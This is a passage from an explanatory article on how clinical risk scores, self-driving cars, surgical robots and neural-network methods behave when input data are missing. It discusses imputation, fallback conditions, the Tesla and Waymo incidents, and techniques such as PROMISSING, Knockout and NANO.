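4. Her condition worsens, but the next score uses the same filled-in values.

Missing data makes a prediction less accurate, and because of step 3, the low score also helps to keep the data missing. Carrying old values forward can prolong the problem. SOFA-2 recommends doing this after the first day, "the rationale being that nonmeasurement suggests stability". This rationale is reasonable if a doctor decided independently of the score that no test was needed, but not if the doctor relied on the score.

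Vital signs provide some protection, since nurses keep measuring them and VC-MAES uses them. But at the alarm threshold Jang and colleagues recommend, the system gave 6.4 alarms per 100 patient-days and identified 59 per cent of deteriorations six hours ahead. They don't report how many of the patients it missed had mostly filled-in results.

Decisions made before surgery may be harder to reverse. A patient whose heart failure is missing from her notes could accept an operation because the calculator gave a low risk, or be sent to an ordinary ward afterwards instead of critical care. Dong and colleagues cite large studies in which many of the patients who died after surgery had never been admitted to critical care. Those studies show that hospitals already fail to identify some high-risk patients, but they don't show that imputation is the reason.

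Overestimating risk can also do harm. The extra false alarms in Daegu would have taken nurses away from other patients. If filling in a missing value with the average overstates a healthy patient's risk, she could miss out on a useful operation.

These studies document wrong inputs, altered scores and, in some cases, worse predictions, but none traces an injury to a filled-in value. A low score could plausibly lead to less care, but none of the studies tested this. In Daegu, for example, staff never saw the predictions, so the scores couldn't have affected anyone's treatment.

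The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because this kind of harm would be hard to recognise. When a patient deteriorates, doctors order the missing tests, and her record soon looks complete. An investigator would need the inputs as they were when the software calculated the reassuring score, including which values it had filled in.

### Testing a model with its blanks

*Maternal early warning scores shown to be methodologically weak*, a review of scores for pregnant women and new mothers, recommends that developers decide how to handle missing values in live use and then validate the model with that same method. A model that will be used with missing inputs should not be validated only on complete records. The review also recommends reporting how much data is missing for each input and why.

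*Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults* describes a plan for a model that predicts blood clots in real time. The developers will fill in missing numbers with the median, partly because multiple imputation is harder to run in live use. They plan to compare the two methods before relying on the median.

Official approval doesn't mean that a product abstains when most of its optional inputs are missing. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* notes that the Korean Ministry of Food and Drug Safety has approved VC-MAES. VC-MAES can produce a score even when 13 of its 19 inputs are missing and have been filled in. In the UK, a software engine for QRISK3 is registered as a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class.

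Validation studies can also leave out the patients with the most missing data. Jang and colleagues evaluated the version of VC-MAES in routine use, which substitutes normal values for missing ones, on 48,790 admissions. They excluded patients who had no vital signs or none of the relevant laboratory tests. Their accuracy figures therefore don't cover patients without any laboratory results, although the software can score them.

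## What should a car or a surgical robot do when its inputs fail?

If a hospital calculator returns no risk estimate, the doctor can still examine the patient and decide without it. A car that loses its cameras at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres every second, and the position of its wheel determines where it goes even if its software outputs nothing. Leaving the wheel where it was is therefore also a decision, and on a bend it can take the car off the road. A surgical robot that loses its inputs while gripping tissue must likewise keep holding it, let go and withdraw, or hand control to a surgeon.

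When a model in a car or surgical robot abstains, the machine needs a fallback action. The software must detect the failed input early enough for the fallback to work, and the fallback must be safer than carrying on.

### The fallback that vehicle rules require

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls the end point of the fallback a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or, if enough of its systems still work, drive back to a depot before stopping.

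The level of automation determines who has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, the car must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. California's vehicle code requires an autonomous car to be able to come to a complete stop if the technology fails and nobody takes control.

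UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, puts numbers on the handover. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds and then brakes at no more than about 4 m/s². At 108 km/h (30 m/s) that works out as follows:

- In 10 seconds of waiting, the car covers 300 metres.
- Braking from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and another 30² / (2 × 4) ≈ 113 metres.

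So the car has to stay in its lane for more than 400 metres after the request. A fallback like this works only if the car still has enough working inputs to drive that far, or if the software detects the problem while the inputs are still usable. A car that has lost all its inputs can only brake, and it may leave its lane if the road bends before it stops.

### How a sensor goes missing

Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can drop out because of a hardware fault or a lost connection. The software can then detect that data are missing because no new frame arrives. Glare, fog, dust and dirt are harder to deal with. A camera pointed at a low sun still delivers a full frame with a number for every pixel, so there are no missing values to fill in, and the mask would record every value as observed. Lidar has a similar ambiguity because the sensor registers no echo both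 when it faces open space and when it has failed.

The car therefore needs a separate detector to identify which inputs are reliable. In effect, this detector estimates the mask. If it misses the glare, no later step can abstain because of the glare.

When the software detects that a frame is missing, it can fill the gap with zeros, which amount to a black image or an empty lidar scan. It can also reuse the last frame, but at 50 km/h a frame half a second old shows a parked lorry 7 metres further away than it is. Or it can use earlier frames or another sensor to predict the missing features (the intermediate numbers a network computes from a sensor's raw data). Lidar can supply the shape and position of a traffic light this way, but not whether it is red.

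Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, describe an add-on for existing detectors that uses both earlier frames and the other sensor:

1. A memory stores the features from each sensor's last six frames.
2. When a sensor drops out, a network predicts how its features have changed since the last frame and adds that change to the last frame's features.
3. A second network estimates how wrong this fill might be at each location.
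4. The camera and lidar features then correct each other, with less weight on locations where the estimated error is large.
5. The fill goes into the memory in place of the missing frame. If the sensor is still out, the next fill builds on it.

The third step preserves some of the information about uncertainty that a single fill normally loses. However, Li and colleagues trained the add-on on complete recordings, so its memory always contained real features. After several frames without a sensor, the memory consists largely of the add-on's own fills, which the error estimates were never trained on. The estimates could therefore be too low in a long outage, when the fills are least accurate. A fill made from earlier frames also cannot include anything that first appears during a total outage, such as a child stepping off the kerb.

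### Detectors tested with a sensor removed

Li and colleagues tested the add-on on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They dropped the camera and lidar inputs independently of each other, so at a drop rate of 30 per cent both were missing 9 per cent of the time, and at 50 per cent both were missing a quarter of the time. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is 100 for a detector that finds every object without false alarms:

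| Detector | Nothing dropped | 30% dropped | 30%, with add-on | 50% dropped | 50%, with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 45.4 | 59.0 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

UniBEV scored lowest with all its inputs but highest at both drop rates, so a ranking on complete data is a poor guide to which detector will do best when inputs are missing. The add-on helped all four detectors, but at a 50 per cent drop rate it recovered 40 per cent of the accuracy CMT had lost and only 9 per cent of what BEVFusion had lost.

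A car's object detector loses more accuracy when lidar fails permanently than when the cameras do. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with sensors randomly removed, kept 85 per cent of its mAP without any cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) also found that clean lidar made up for blocked cameras, but detection dropped significantly without lidar. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports an mAP of 70.6 for its own detector with camera input missing, and notes that two older designs are less robust: TransFusion fails without lidar, and SparseFusion can't run if either sensor is completely unavailable. Producing no output is a crude form of abstention, but the rest of the car's software can at least detect it.

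Like the AUROC, mAP uses a detector's confidence only to rank the objects it reports, so a detector that becomes far too confident after losing its lidar can keep the same score. The mAP scores in *MambaFusion* therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that its detector preserves "essential safety margins" after losing a sensor.

Missed objects are a more serious problem. A detector of this kind outputs a list of objects, each with a confidence. If it misses a stopped car, the planning software receives the same list as if the car weren't there. Low confidence in the other objects wouldn't help. To abstain about a stretch of road, the system would have to report which areas it can't observe, and mAP doesn't score such reports.

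### Did Tesla's software detect that its cameras were impaired?

Tesla's driver assistance relies on cameras, with no radar or lidar as backup. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and alert the driver. In October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how well this software works.

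On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The document that opened the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another, along with six more recent incidents for review.

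In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. There may have been more than nine crashes, since NHTSA reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

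On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. The regulator asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and asked whether public statements such as Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" match what the system can do.

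Several of NHTSA's questions are about where Tesla sets the threshold for an alert. The agency wants the detector's counts of correct alerts, false alerts and missed conditions, along with any updates meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. A more sensitive detector would catch more glare, but it would also trigger braking and alerts when nothing was wrong, and drivers may learn to ignore the alerts. Without the detector's counts, outsiders can't judge whether Tesla chose a reasonable threshold or the detector is poor.

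Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. By early December 2026, neither Tesla nor NHTSA had announced a recall over visibility, and the investigation still appeared to be open. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

The three NHTSA documents describe software that kept driving with inputs it had not identified as bad. This failure occurs at an earlier stage than imputation, and none of the documents attributes a crash to imputation. In a Level 2 system, it also disables the fallback, because a driver can't take over in time without knowing there is a reason to.

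### What happened when Waymo's cars were cautious

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. The sensors on Waymo's robotaxis were working, but the cars could no longer use those lights to tell whose turn it was to go.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases they also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait in place for the answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally work this way when their software can't determine what to do.

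Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), appeared three days later. It reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delays contributed to congestion. In a filing with California's utilities regulator the following month, Waymo (2026) said the cars had few problems for the first five hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

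Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars were waiting for an answer about a dark signal.

Waymo's accounts leave out the worst consequences. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing in March 2026, reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. At least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for emergency services.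 In its filing, Waymo had declined to speculate about what emergency crews experienced and mentioned only two cars that the crews had moved by hand.

SFCTA and KQED both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number appears to be Waymo's count of stops rather than of cars. There were 829 cars in the area, so each stopped nearly twice on average.

Each request for confirmation may have been sensible, since a wrong guess at a dark junction could kill someone, but the same event caused all of them at once. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. Suppose each request takes an operator one minute. At 60 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, so after ten minutes a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. The waiting cars then hold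 up traffic, including other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other, so clearing them could depend on moving particular cars first.

Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed any of this. Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars, which seems right for the individual car. But a policy of stopping and asking includes the people who answer, and Waymo had set up its confirmation rules when its fleet was smaller. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the scale of the blackout had combined with "our system's cautious approach" to dark signals.

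Waymo has mainly responded by giving its cars more information. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars treat dark signals there as part of the blackout and send fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These changes were designed around this blackout and should shorten the queue in another one. If the whole fleet needed help for some other reason, the cars would still send their requests to the same operators. Since July 2026, a state law has also required companies to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds.

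In the crashes under investigation, Tesla's software kept driving when it should have alerted the driver. Waymo's cars, by contrast, often stopped where they could probably have gone. We can't tell from these figures which problem was worse, because nobody knows how many collisions Waymo's stops prevented.

### When a surgical robot loses its view

In keyhole surgery, the only view of the operation comes from an endoscope, a camera inside the body. Smoke from a cauterising instrument, or blood or condensation on the lens, can obscure that view within seconds.

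With the surgical robots in common use, the surgeon, rather than the software, decides what to do when an input fails. The best known, da Vinci, copies the hand movements of a surgeon who watches the endoscope picture at a console. If the picture clouds over, she stops, and the team takes out the endoscope and cleans it. The instruments stop following her hands if she takes her head out of the viewer. If the robot fails, the team can remove the instruments and finish the operation by ordinary keyhole or open surgery.

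A robot that performed surgery by itself would need its own fallback, and no single one is safe at every stage. Holding still is the closest equivalent of stopping a car, but the patient keeps breathing, so tissue can move against the stationary instrument and tear. Letting go is harmless if the robot is lifting a fold of fat but dangerous if it is pinching a bleeding artery shut. Withdrawing would mean moving a sharp instrument through a space the robot can no longer see. The right choice depends on what the robot was doing when it lost its view, so it would have to keep track of that without the camera.

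Handing over control is also harder for a surgical robot than for a car, because a driver whose car has lost its cameras can usually still see through the windscreen, while a surgeon who takes over from the robot gets the same clouded picture. Someone has to clean the lens before the surgeon takes over, and the robot needs a safe way to wait until then.

Imputation is possible here too. Researchers have built networks that remove smoke from endoscope pictures. Such a network can recover tissue that is faintly visible through thin smoke, but where thick smoke hides the tissue completely, it has to generate a replacement without any view of what is there. The resulting clean picture could give a surgeon or a robot false confidence about the position of a blood vessel.

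There is very little published evidence on how autonomous surgical robots respond to losing their view. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, outside the body, without human help. The robot still succeeded when the team stained the tissue with a blood-like dye, but coping with tissue that looks different is easier than coping with no view at all. The warning from Kia and colleagues about robotic surgery is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what a robot does when it loses its view while holding tissue.

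## Can a network be built to become less decisive as inputs disappear?

A car or a robot can switch to a safe fallback only if its software signals that a prediction has become unreliable. One way to provide that signal is to leave the network unchanged and add a standard measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through a network many times, switches off a random part of the network each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) tests this on models that follow patients over time, replacing the removed inputs with averages. With half of the input channels gone, a transformer's error more than tripled, but its measured uncertainty fell by 60 per cent. With three quarters gone, the uncertainty was lower still. This is probably because the rescaled averages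 are close to zero, which leaves little signal for dropout to disturb.

In that test, the inputs disappeared only after training. To respond sensibly to missing inputs, a network needs either a layer designed to handle them or training on examples with missing inputs.

### A neuron that cancels its missing inputs

PROMISSING, the method that Kia and colleagues propose in the paper of that name, changes only the first layer. When feature j is missing, a PROMISSING neuron substitutes a number called a neutraliser:

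uⱼ = −b / (p × wⱼ)

Here b is the neuron's bias, p is the number of features and wⱼ is the weight on the missing one. The neuron then multiplies the neutraliser by wⱼ as it would any input, so the weight cancels out and every missing feature contributes −b/p. If q of the p features are measured, the result is

a = (sum of wᵢxᵢ over the measured features) + (q / p) × b

For example, a neuron might have four inputs with weights of 0.5, −0.3, 2 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.8. The first two inputs are 2 and 1, and the other two are missing.

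1. The measured inputs contribute 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7.
2. The neutralisers are −0.8 / (4 × 2) = −0.1 and −0.8 / (4 × −0.4) = 0.5.
3. Multiplied by their weights, they contribute −0.2 each.
4. The total is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.1, which is the measured part plus half the bias.

The neuron behaves like an ordinary one when no inputs are missing. When all four are missing, the neutralisers cancel the whole bias and the total is zero, whatever the weights are. The method adds no weights to learn and requires no assumptions about why values are missing.

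PROMISSING is closer to filling with a constant than Kia and colleagues suggest. They argue that it differs because each neuron has its own weights and bias, and so inserts a different number for the same missing lactate. But the method is equivalent to zero filling with a bias that shrinks as more inputs go missing. Zero filling also removes the missing terms but keeps the whole bias, so it would give 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 for the same two gaps.

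The bias shrinks according to how many features are missing, regardless of which ones. In the example, it would halve even if the two missing inputs had weights near zero. A Pattern Embedded Neural Network instead receives the whole mask, which identifies the missing features.

Kia and colleagues saw a different problem. If a neuron has thousands of inputs and nearly all are missing, its total will be close to zero, and the few measured values may have no effect. Their modified version, mPROMISSING, gives each neuron one more learned weight, w꜀, which comes into play in proportion to the number of missing features, r:

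a = (sum of wᵢxᵢ over the measured features) + (q × b + r × w꜀) / p

If w꜀ is 0.6, the neuron in the example outputs 0.7 + (1.6 + 1.2) / 4 = 1.4. When all inputs are missing, it outputs w꜀. Rearranging the formula shows that this is ordinary zero filling with one extra input, the share of missing features. A developer could get the same function by adding that share as a column to a zero-filled dataset.

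That extra information can be useful. On a small simulated problem with values missing not at random, both versions clearly beat zero filling, from which they differ only in the shrinking bias or extra weight. On 28 public classification datasets, they lost about as little AUROC as the better imputers. An ensemble of decision trees that handles missing values itself did best in every setting.

### From a zero in the first layer to a prediction

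A network can predict something other than 50 per cent even when every first-layer neuron totals zero, because PROMISSING shrinks the biases in the first layer only. With ReLU or tanh units, the first layer passes zeros to the second, which adds its own biases, as does each layer after it. If the hidden layers contribute nothing and the output neuron has a bias of 1.5, the prediction for a patient with no measurements is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

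A logistic regression has no later layers, so there the prediction does go to exactly 0.5. The earlier example with eight independent features, weights of 1 and an intercept of 2 shows how it gets there. The table applies PROMISSING to that model when the measured features add up to zero:

| Features missing | Average filling | PROMISSING | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
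| 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

PROMISSING's estimate is nearly right when one input is missing, and when four are missing it is closer than the estimate from filling the gaps with averages. For the patient with no measurements, PROMISSING's estimate is too low and average filling's is too high, with PROMISSING further off.

PROMISSING can also make a model more decisive, because it shrinks only the intercept, not the whole score. In the earlier case, where four features are missing and the other four add up to −4, average filling gives a probability of 12 per cent, while the correct figure is 22. PROMISSING removes half of the intercept, which was pulling the score up, so the score falls from −2 to −3 and the probability to 5 per cent. The model is then 95 per cent confident in "no", compared with 88 per cent under average filling.

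These figures come from weights fitted to complete records. A network trained with PROMISSING from the start would learn different weights, so its behaviour would have to be tested.

### Taking data away from 17 patients

Kia and colleagues used data from a trial in which patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder took the drug amisulpride for four weeks. The task was to predict which of the 376 patients who finished this phase would go into remission. The data covered 211 measures in 12 modalities, including symptom scales, demographics, lifestyle and proteins in the blood. About 13 per cent of the values were missing, and only 17 patients had complete records.

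The methods predicted about equally well. PROMISSING had an AUROC of 0.67, and both mPROMISSING and nearest-neighbour imputation had 0.66. Discarding features with missing values gave 0.61. These scores are all modest, since random guessing gets 0.5.

The researchers trained the models on the 359 patients with incomplete records and tested them on the 17 with complete records. They removed the test patients' modalities one at a time in random order, and repeated this 100 times. As information disappeared, predictions from both PROMISSING models moved steadily towards 0.5, although the original version ended slightly below it. The model with imputation kept giving definite predictions.

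This is the main evidence that the method makes a network less decisive, and it has several weaknesses. The result rests on only 17 patients, even though the removal was repeated in 100 different orders. The imputation method was also a weak baseline. Because many features were categorical, it copied each missing value from the single most similar patient, so a patient with one modality left got a record copied almost entirely from someone else. Imputation also could not run with all 12 modalities removed, so the experiment never compared it with PROMISSING on the completely unmeasured samples that the paper warns about.

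A bigger doubt comes from the training data, because Kia and colleagues added copies of each training record with different sets of modalities removed. Their total of 1,919,010 records matches the number produced by removing every possible set of up to ten modalities from the records of 470 patients, after balancing the classes. About 31,000 of those records had only two modalities left, and half of these belonged to patients who went into remission. A network trained on such records will learn to predict close to 0.5 when most inputs are missing, even if it has an ordinary first layer.

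The paper does not say clearly whether the imputation model trained on the same copies. If it did, the comparison is some evidence for PROMISSING, but otherwise the extra records alone could explain the difference. Average filling with the same training records would have been a useful comparison.

The network's design also suggests that training was responsible. The PROMISSING layers fed into a small classifier for each modality, then a layer that combined them, then an output layer, each with its own biases. Nothing in the PROMISSING layers forced these biases to add up to an output of 0.5.

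Finally, 0.5 is not the base rate, because 67 per cent of the patients went into remission. The researchers had resampled the smaller group in the training data until the two groups were equal in size. The paper describes the network's decisions as "calibrated with the amount of information" it receives, but calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match outcomes. With 17 patients, there was little chance of checking this, and the paper reports no such check.

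### Averaging the first layer's responses

The first-layer neurons of Śmieja and Struski, which output their average response over the possible fills, need a model of those fills. The method uses a mixture of bell curves, whose shapes the network can adjust during training. For a ReLU neuron whose total would be normally distributed with average m and standard deviation s, the average response is

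m × Φ(m / s) + s × φ(m / s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. Suppose the two missing inputs in the four-input example are independent with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The total then has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2² + 0.4² = 4.16, so s ≈ 2.04 and the neuron outputs about 1.77. That is more than the 1.5 from average filling, because ReLU cuts off the negative totals but keeps the large positive ones.

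For an unmeasured patient, each neuron averages over the whole population. Whether this leads to the right prediction depends on the later layers. The eight-feature model can be written as a network with two ReLU neurons, one that computes the positive part of the score and one that computes the negative part, and an output that subtracts the second from the first. Their outputs are:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference | Prediction |
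|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, all results average | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Unmeasured | 2.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

The prediction for the unmeasured patient is exactly as overconfident as with average filling, but the next layer now receives different inputs for the two patients. A score can't be both positive and negative, so two positive outputs indicate uncertainty, and a network with more layers could learn to lower its confidence when it receives them. Śmieja and Struski prove more generally that if two sets of plausible values differ, at least one possible ReLU neuron responds to them differently on average. The first layer can therefore preserve the information about uncertainty, but the later layers must be trained to use it.

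The accuracy test used 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 values and belonging to one of five classes. A network with complete data got 83.6 per cent right.

| Values removed | Average filling | MICE | Missing inputs dropped, rest scaled up | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.9 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| 50% | 70.3 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 81.7 |
| 75% | 62.4 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
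| 90% | 59.6 | 67.0 | 74.9 | 76.0 |

MICE did as well until most of the data were gone. With 90 per cent gone, dropping the missing inputs and scaling up the others came within about a percentage point, without any model of the missing values. These results don't measure confidence.

The network uses the mixture only for incomplete records, so a training set with few gaps provides little data for estimating it. In comments published by the NIPS conference (2018), one reviewer asked how trustworthy the estimate would be in that case. The paper advises training on incomplete data if the network will later receive incomplete records, and suggests estimating the mixture separately when there are plenty of complete ones.

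Other researchers have tried to preserve the uncertainty beyond the first layer. *How to Deal with Missing Data in Supervised Deep Learning?* proposes modeling the features and the outcome jointly and averaging over the missing values. If the model is accurate, a patient with no measurements gets the base rate, but the software has to run the network on many possible records.

In *Evolving Multi-Channel Confidence-Aware Activation Functions for Missing Data with Channel Propagation*, Shahabi Sani, Najiantabriz and colleagues (2026) instead send a missingness score through every layer along with the values. Each neuron's score is the share of its total weight, ignoring signs, that falls on missing inputs. In the four-input example, the score is (2 + 0.4) / 3.2 = 75 per cent, although only half the inputs are missing. Unlike PROMISSING, this method takes account of which features are missing.

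The network also receives a confidence for each filled-in value, set by a cruder rule. It is 1 minus the share of training records that lack the feature, with a minimum of 0.1. This measures how often records include the feature, not how well an average predicts it. A search program then looks for activation functions that use all three numbers and classify well. Shahabi Sani and colleagues report better classification when inputs are missing, but the search rewards accuracy and does nothing to push the probabilities towards the right values.

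### Hiding inputs during training

*Knockout* leaves the network's design unchanged and alters the training data:

1. Choose a placeholder for each feature that no real value could equal, such as −1 for a feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. In about half of the training batches, hide a random selection of features by replacing them with their placeholders, and leave the outcome as it is.
3. Train as usual, with a fresh random selection each time.
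4. At use, put the same placeholders in the gaps.

Suppose the software hides every feature of a randomly chosen patient, so the network receives only placeholders. Because the choice was unrelated to the patient's health, 10 per cent of such cases have sepsis, the same rate as among all patients. The network therefore minimises its average loss by predicting 10 per cent. The same reasoning applies to every other combination of hidden features, so one network can learn all 256 predictors for eight features. *Knockout* proves this for a sufficiently flexible network with enough data.

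Because the values are hidden at random, the result is a base rate for everybody. If real gaps are informative, developers can mark them with a separate placeholder. In a test on predicting Alzheimer's disease, the researchers used −10 for values that were really missing and 10 for values they had hidden. A hospital could then enter 10 for its missing values when those gaps no longer mean what they did in the training data.

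The paper is unusual in measuring probabilities. In a simulation with two continuous features and two classes, the researchers removed one feature and compared four ways of predicting from the other:

| Method | Wrong predictions | Distance from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Train on complete records, fill with the average at use | 39.7% | Not finite |
| Hide features in training, with the average as placeholder | 35.5% | 0.0179 |
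| Hide features in training, with an impossible value as placeholder | 25.6% | 0.0003 |
| Fit a separate model to the remaining feature | 25.3% | 0.0006 |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Hiding features raised the error rate on complete records only slightly, from 0.03 to 0.07 per cent. The choice of placeholder mattered a lot, because real values can lie close to an average.

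For images, however, the impossible value worked worst. Networks that outlined tumours in brain scans did less well when −1 replaced a missing scan than when an average image did, possibly because such extreme inputs made training unstable. An average image can't be mistaken for a real scan either, since no real scan looks like one.

In a test on detecting prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan, hiding scans during training gave uneven gains. With only the T2 scan available, it raised the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.64. F1 combines the share of cancers that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.687 to 0.694. If both models used the same cut-off, this suggests that the ordinary model ranked patients about as well but gave probabilities that were generally too high or too low, and that hiding scans mainly corrected this. With only the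 ADC scan, the ordinary model was better on both measures.

None of these tests covered a sample with every input missing. The tumour test always left at least one scan in place. The Alzheimer's network also used a loss that gave the rarer outcomes extra weight, which moves its probabilities away from the true rates.

Random hiding may not prepare a network for empty records either. If the software hides each of eight features with a probability of 0.3, it hides all eight in only 0.3⁸, or about 7 in 100,000, of the records. With 20 features, it practically never hides them all. Developers can fix this by hiding every feature in, say, 1 per cent of training records. They can use any patient with a known outcome for this, so they don't need real patients without measurements. With 10,000 patients and a base rate of 10 per cent, the standard error of the base rate is 0.3 percentage points.

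### Marking an estimate as unreliable

The methods so far treat a feature as either measured or missing. In practice, a doctor may have yesterday's lactate or a guess from another test. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, let a network use such an estimate according to its reliability. The network first converts each value into a code, a list of numbers that the later layers process. It also learns one "not observed" code for each feature. The input is then a blend:

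α × (code of the estimate) + (1 − α) × ("not observed" code)

A trusted measurement has α = 1. At α = 0 the estimate has no effect at all, so a wild guess and a blank give the same input. Between the two, the recommended weight is

α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is how uncertain the value was before the estimate and σ is the typical error of the estimate. If the error is twice the original uncertainty, α is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The formula is exact for bell-shaped errors in the codes, and an approximation for errors in the original units.

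Leng and colleagues trained 3,375 models on 11 datasets, using nine types of network. They hid 30 per cent of the values and measured how well the networks recovered them. Without estimates, NANO was about as accurate as the alternatives. One alternative, the average-response method, had or tied for the lowest error in only four of 20 comparisons.

Adding estimates with an α between 0.05 and 0.25 improved NANO's predictions on every dataset. But the researchers made these estimates by adding errors to the true values, so each one contained new information about the hidden value. A value filled in from the patient's other features contains no new information, so there is no reason to expect the same gain.

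The most relevant result for imputation is that misstating the reliability of estimates made predictions worse. The networks received a mixture of good and poor estimates. When the researchers marked every estimate as fully trusted, as a standard network does with filled-in values, the typical error on numerical features was 124 per cent higher than with the correct weights. When they gave poor estimates an α of 0.9, the predictions were worse than with no estimates at all. Giving good estimates too little weight, with an α of 0.1, also raised the error by 65 per cent.

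Leng and colleagues also checked the networks' uncertainty against the true values. Ranges meant to contain the true value 50 per cent of the time did so about 74 per cent of the time, and ranges meant to contain it 80 per cent of the time did so about 90 per cent. The networks were therefore too cautious on average when three in ten values were hidden. The study did not include test records with every value hidden.

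NANO has another code for features that don't apply, such as the time since last contact for a customer the bank has never contacted. Separating these from unknown values brought small but fairly consistent improvements.

### What an unmeasured patient gets

Two patients without measurements look identical to any of these networks. Unless the software adds random numbers, each method therefore gives all such patients the same prediction:

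| Method | First layer, with everything missing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| PROMISSING | Zeros, with ReLU or tanh units | Set by the later biases; 0.5 if there are no later layers |
| mPROMISSING | Each neuron's extra weight | Learned |
| Average response | Average over the whole population | Can remain overconfident unless later layers learn to correct it |
| Knockout | Response to a row of placeholders | The base rate, after training on fully hidden records |
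| NANO | Response to a row of "not observed" codes | Learned |

All five could learn to predict the base rate for an empty record if the training data included enough such records, and so could a network that simply fills missing values with averages. The first layer affects how easily a network learns this and how it handles patients with only some measurements, but the training data determine what it predicts when every input is missing. The penalty on rising confidence from Ma, Zhang and colleagues doesn't determine that prediction either, because it compares predictions with each other and not with the base rate.

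### Is 0.5 or the base rate the right target?

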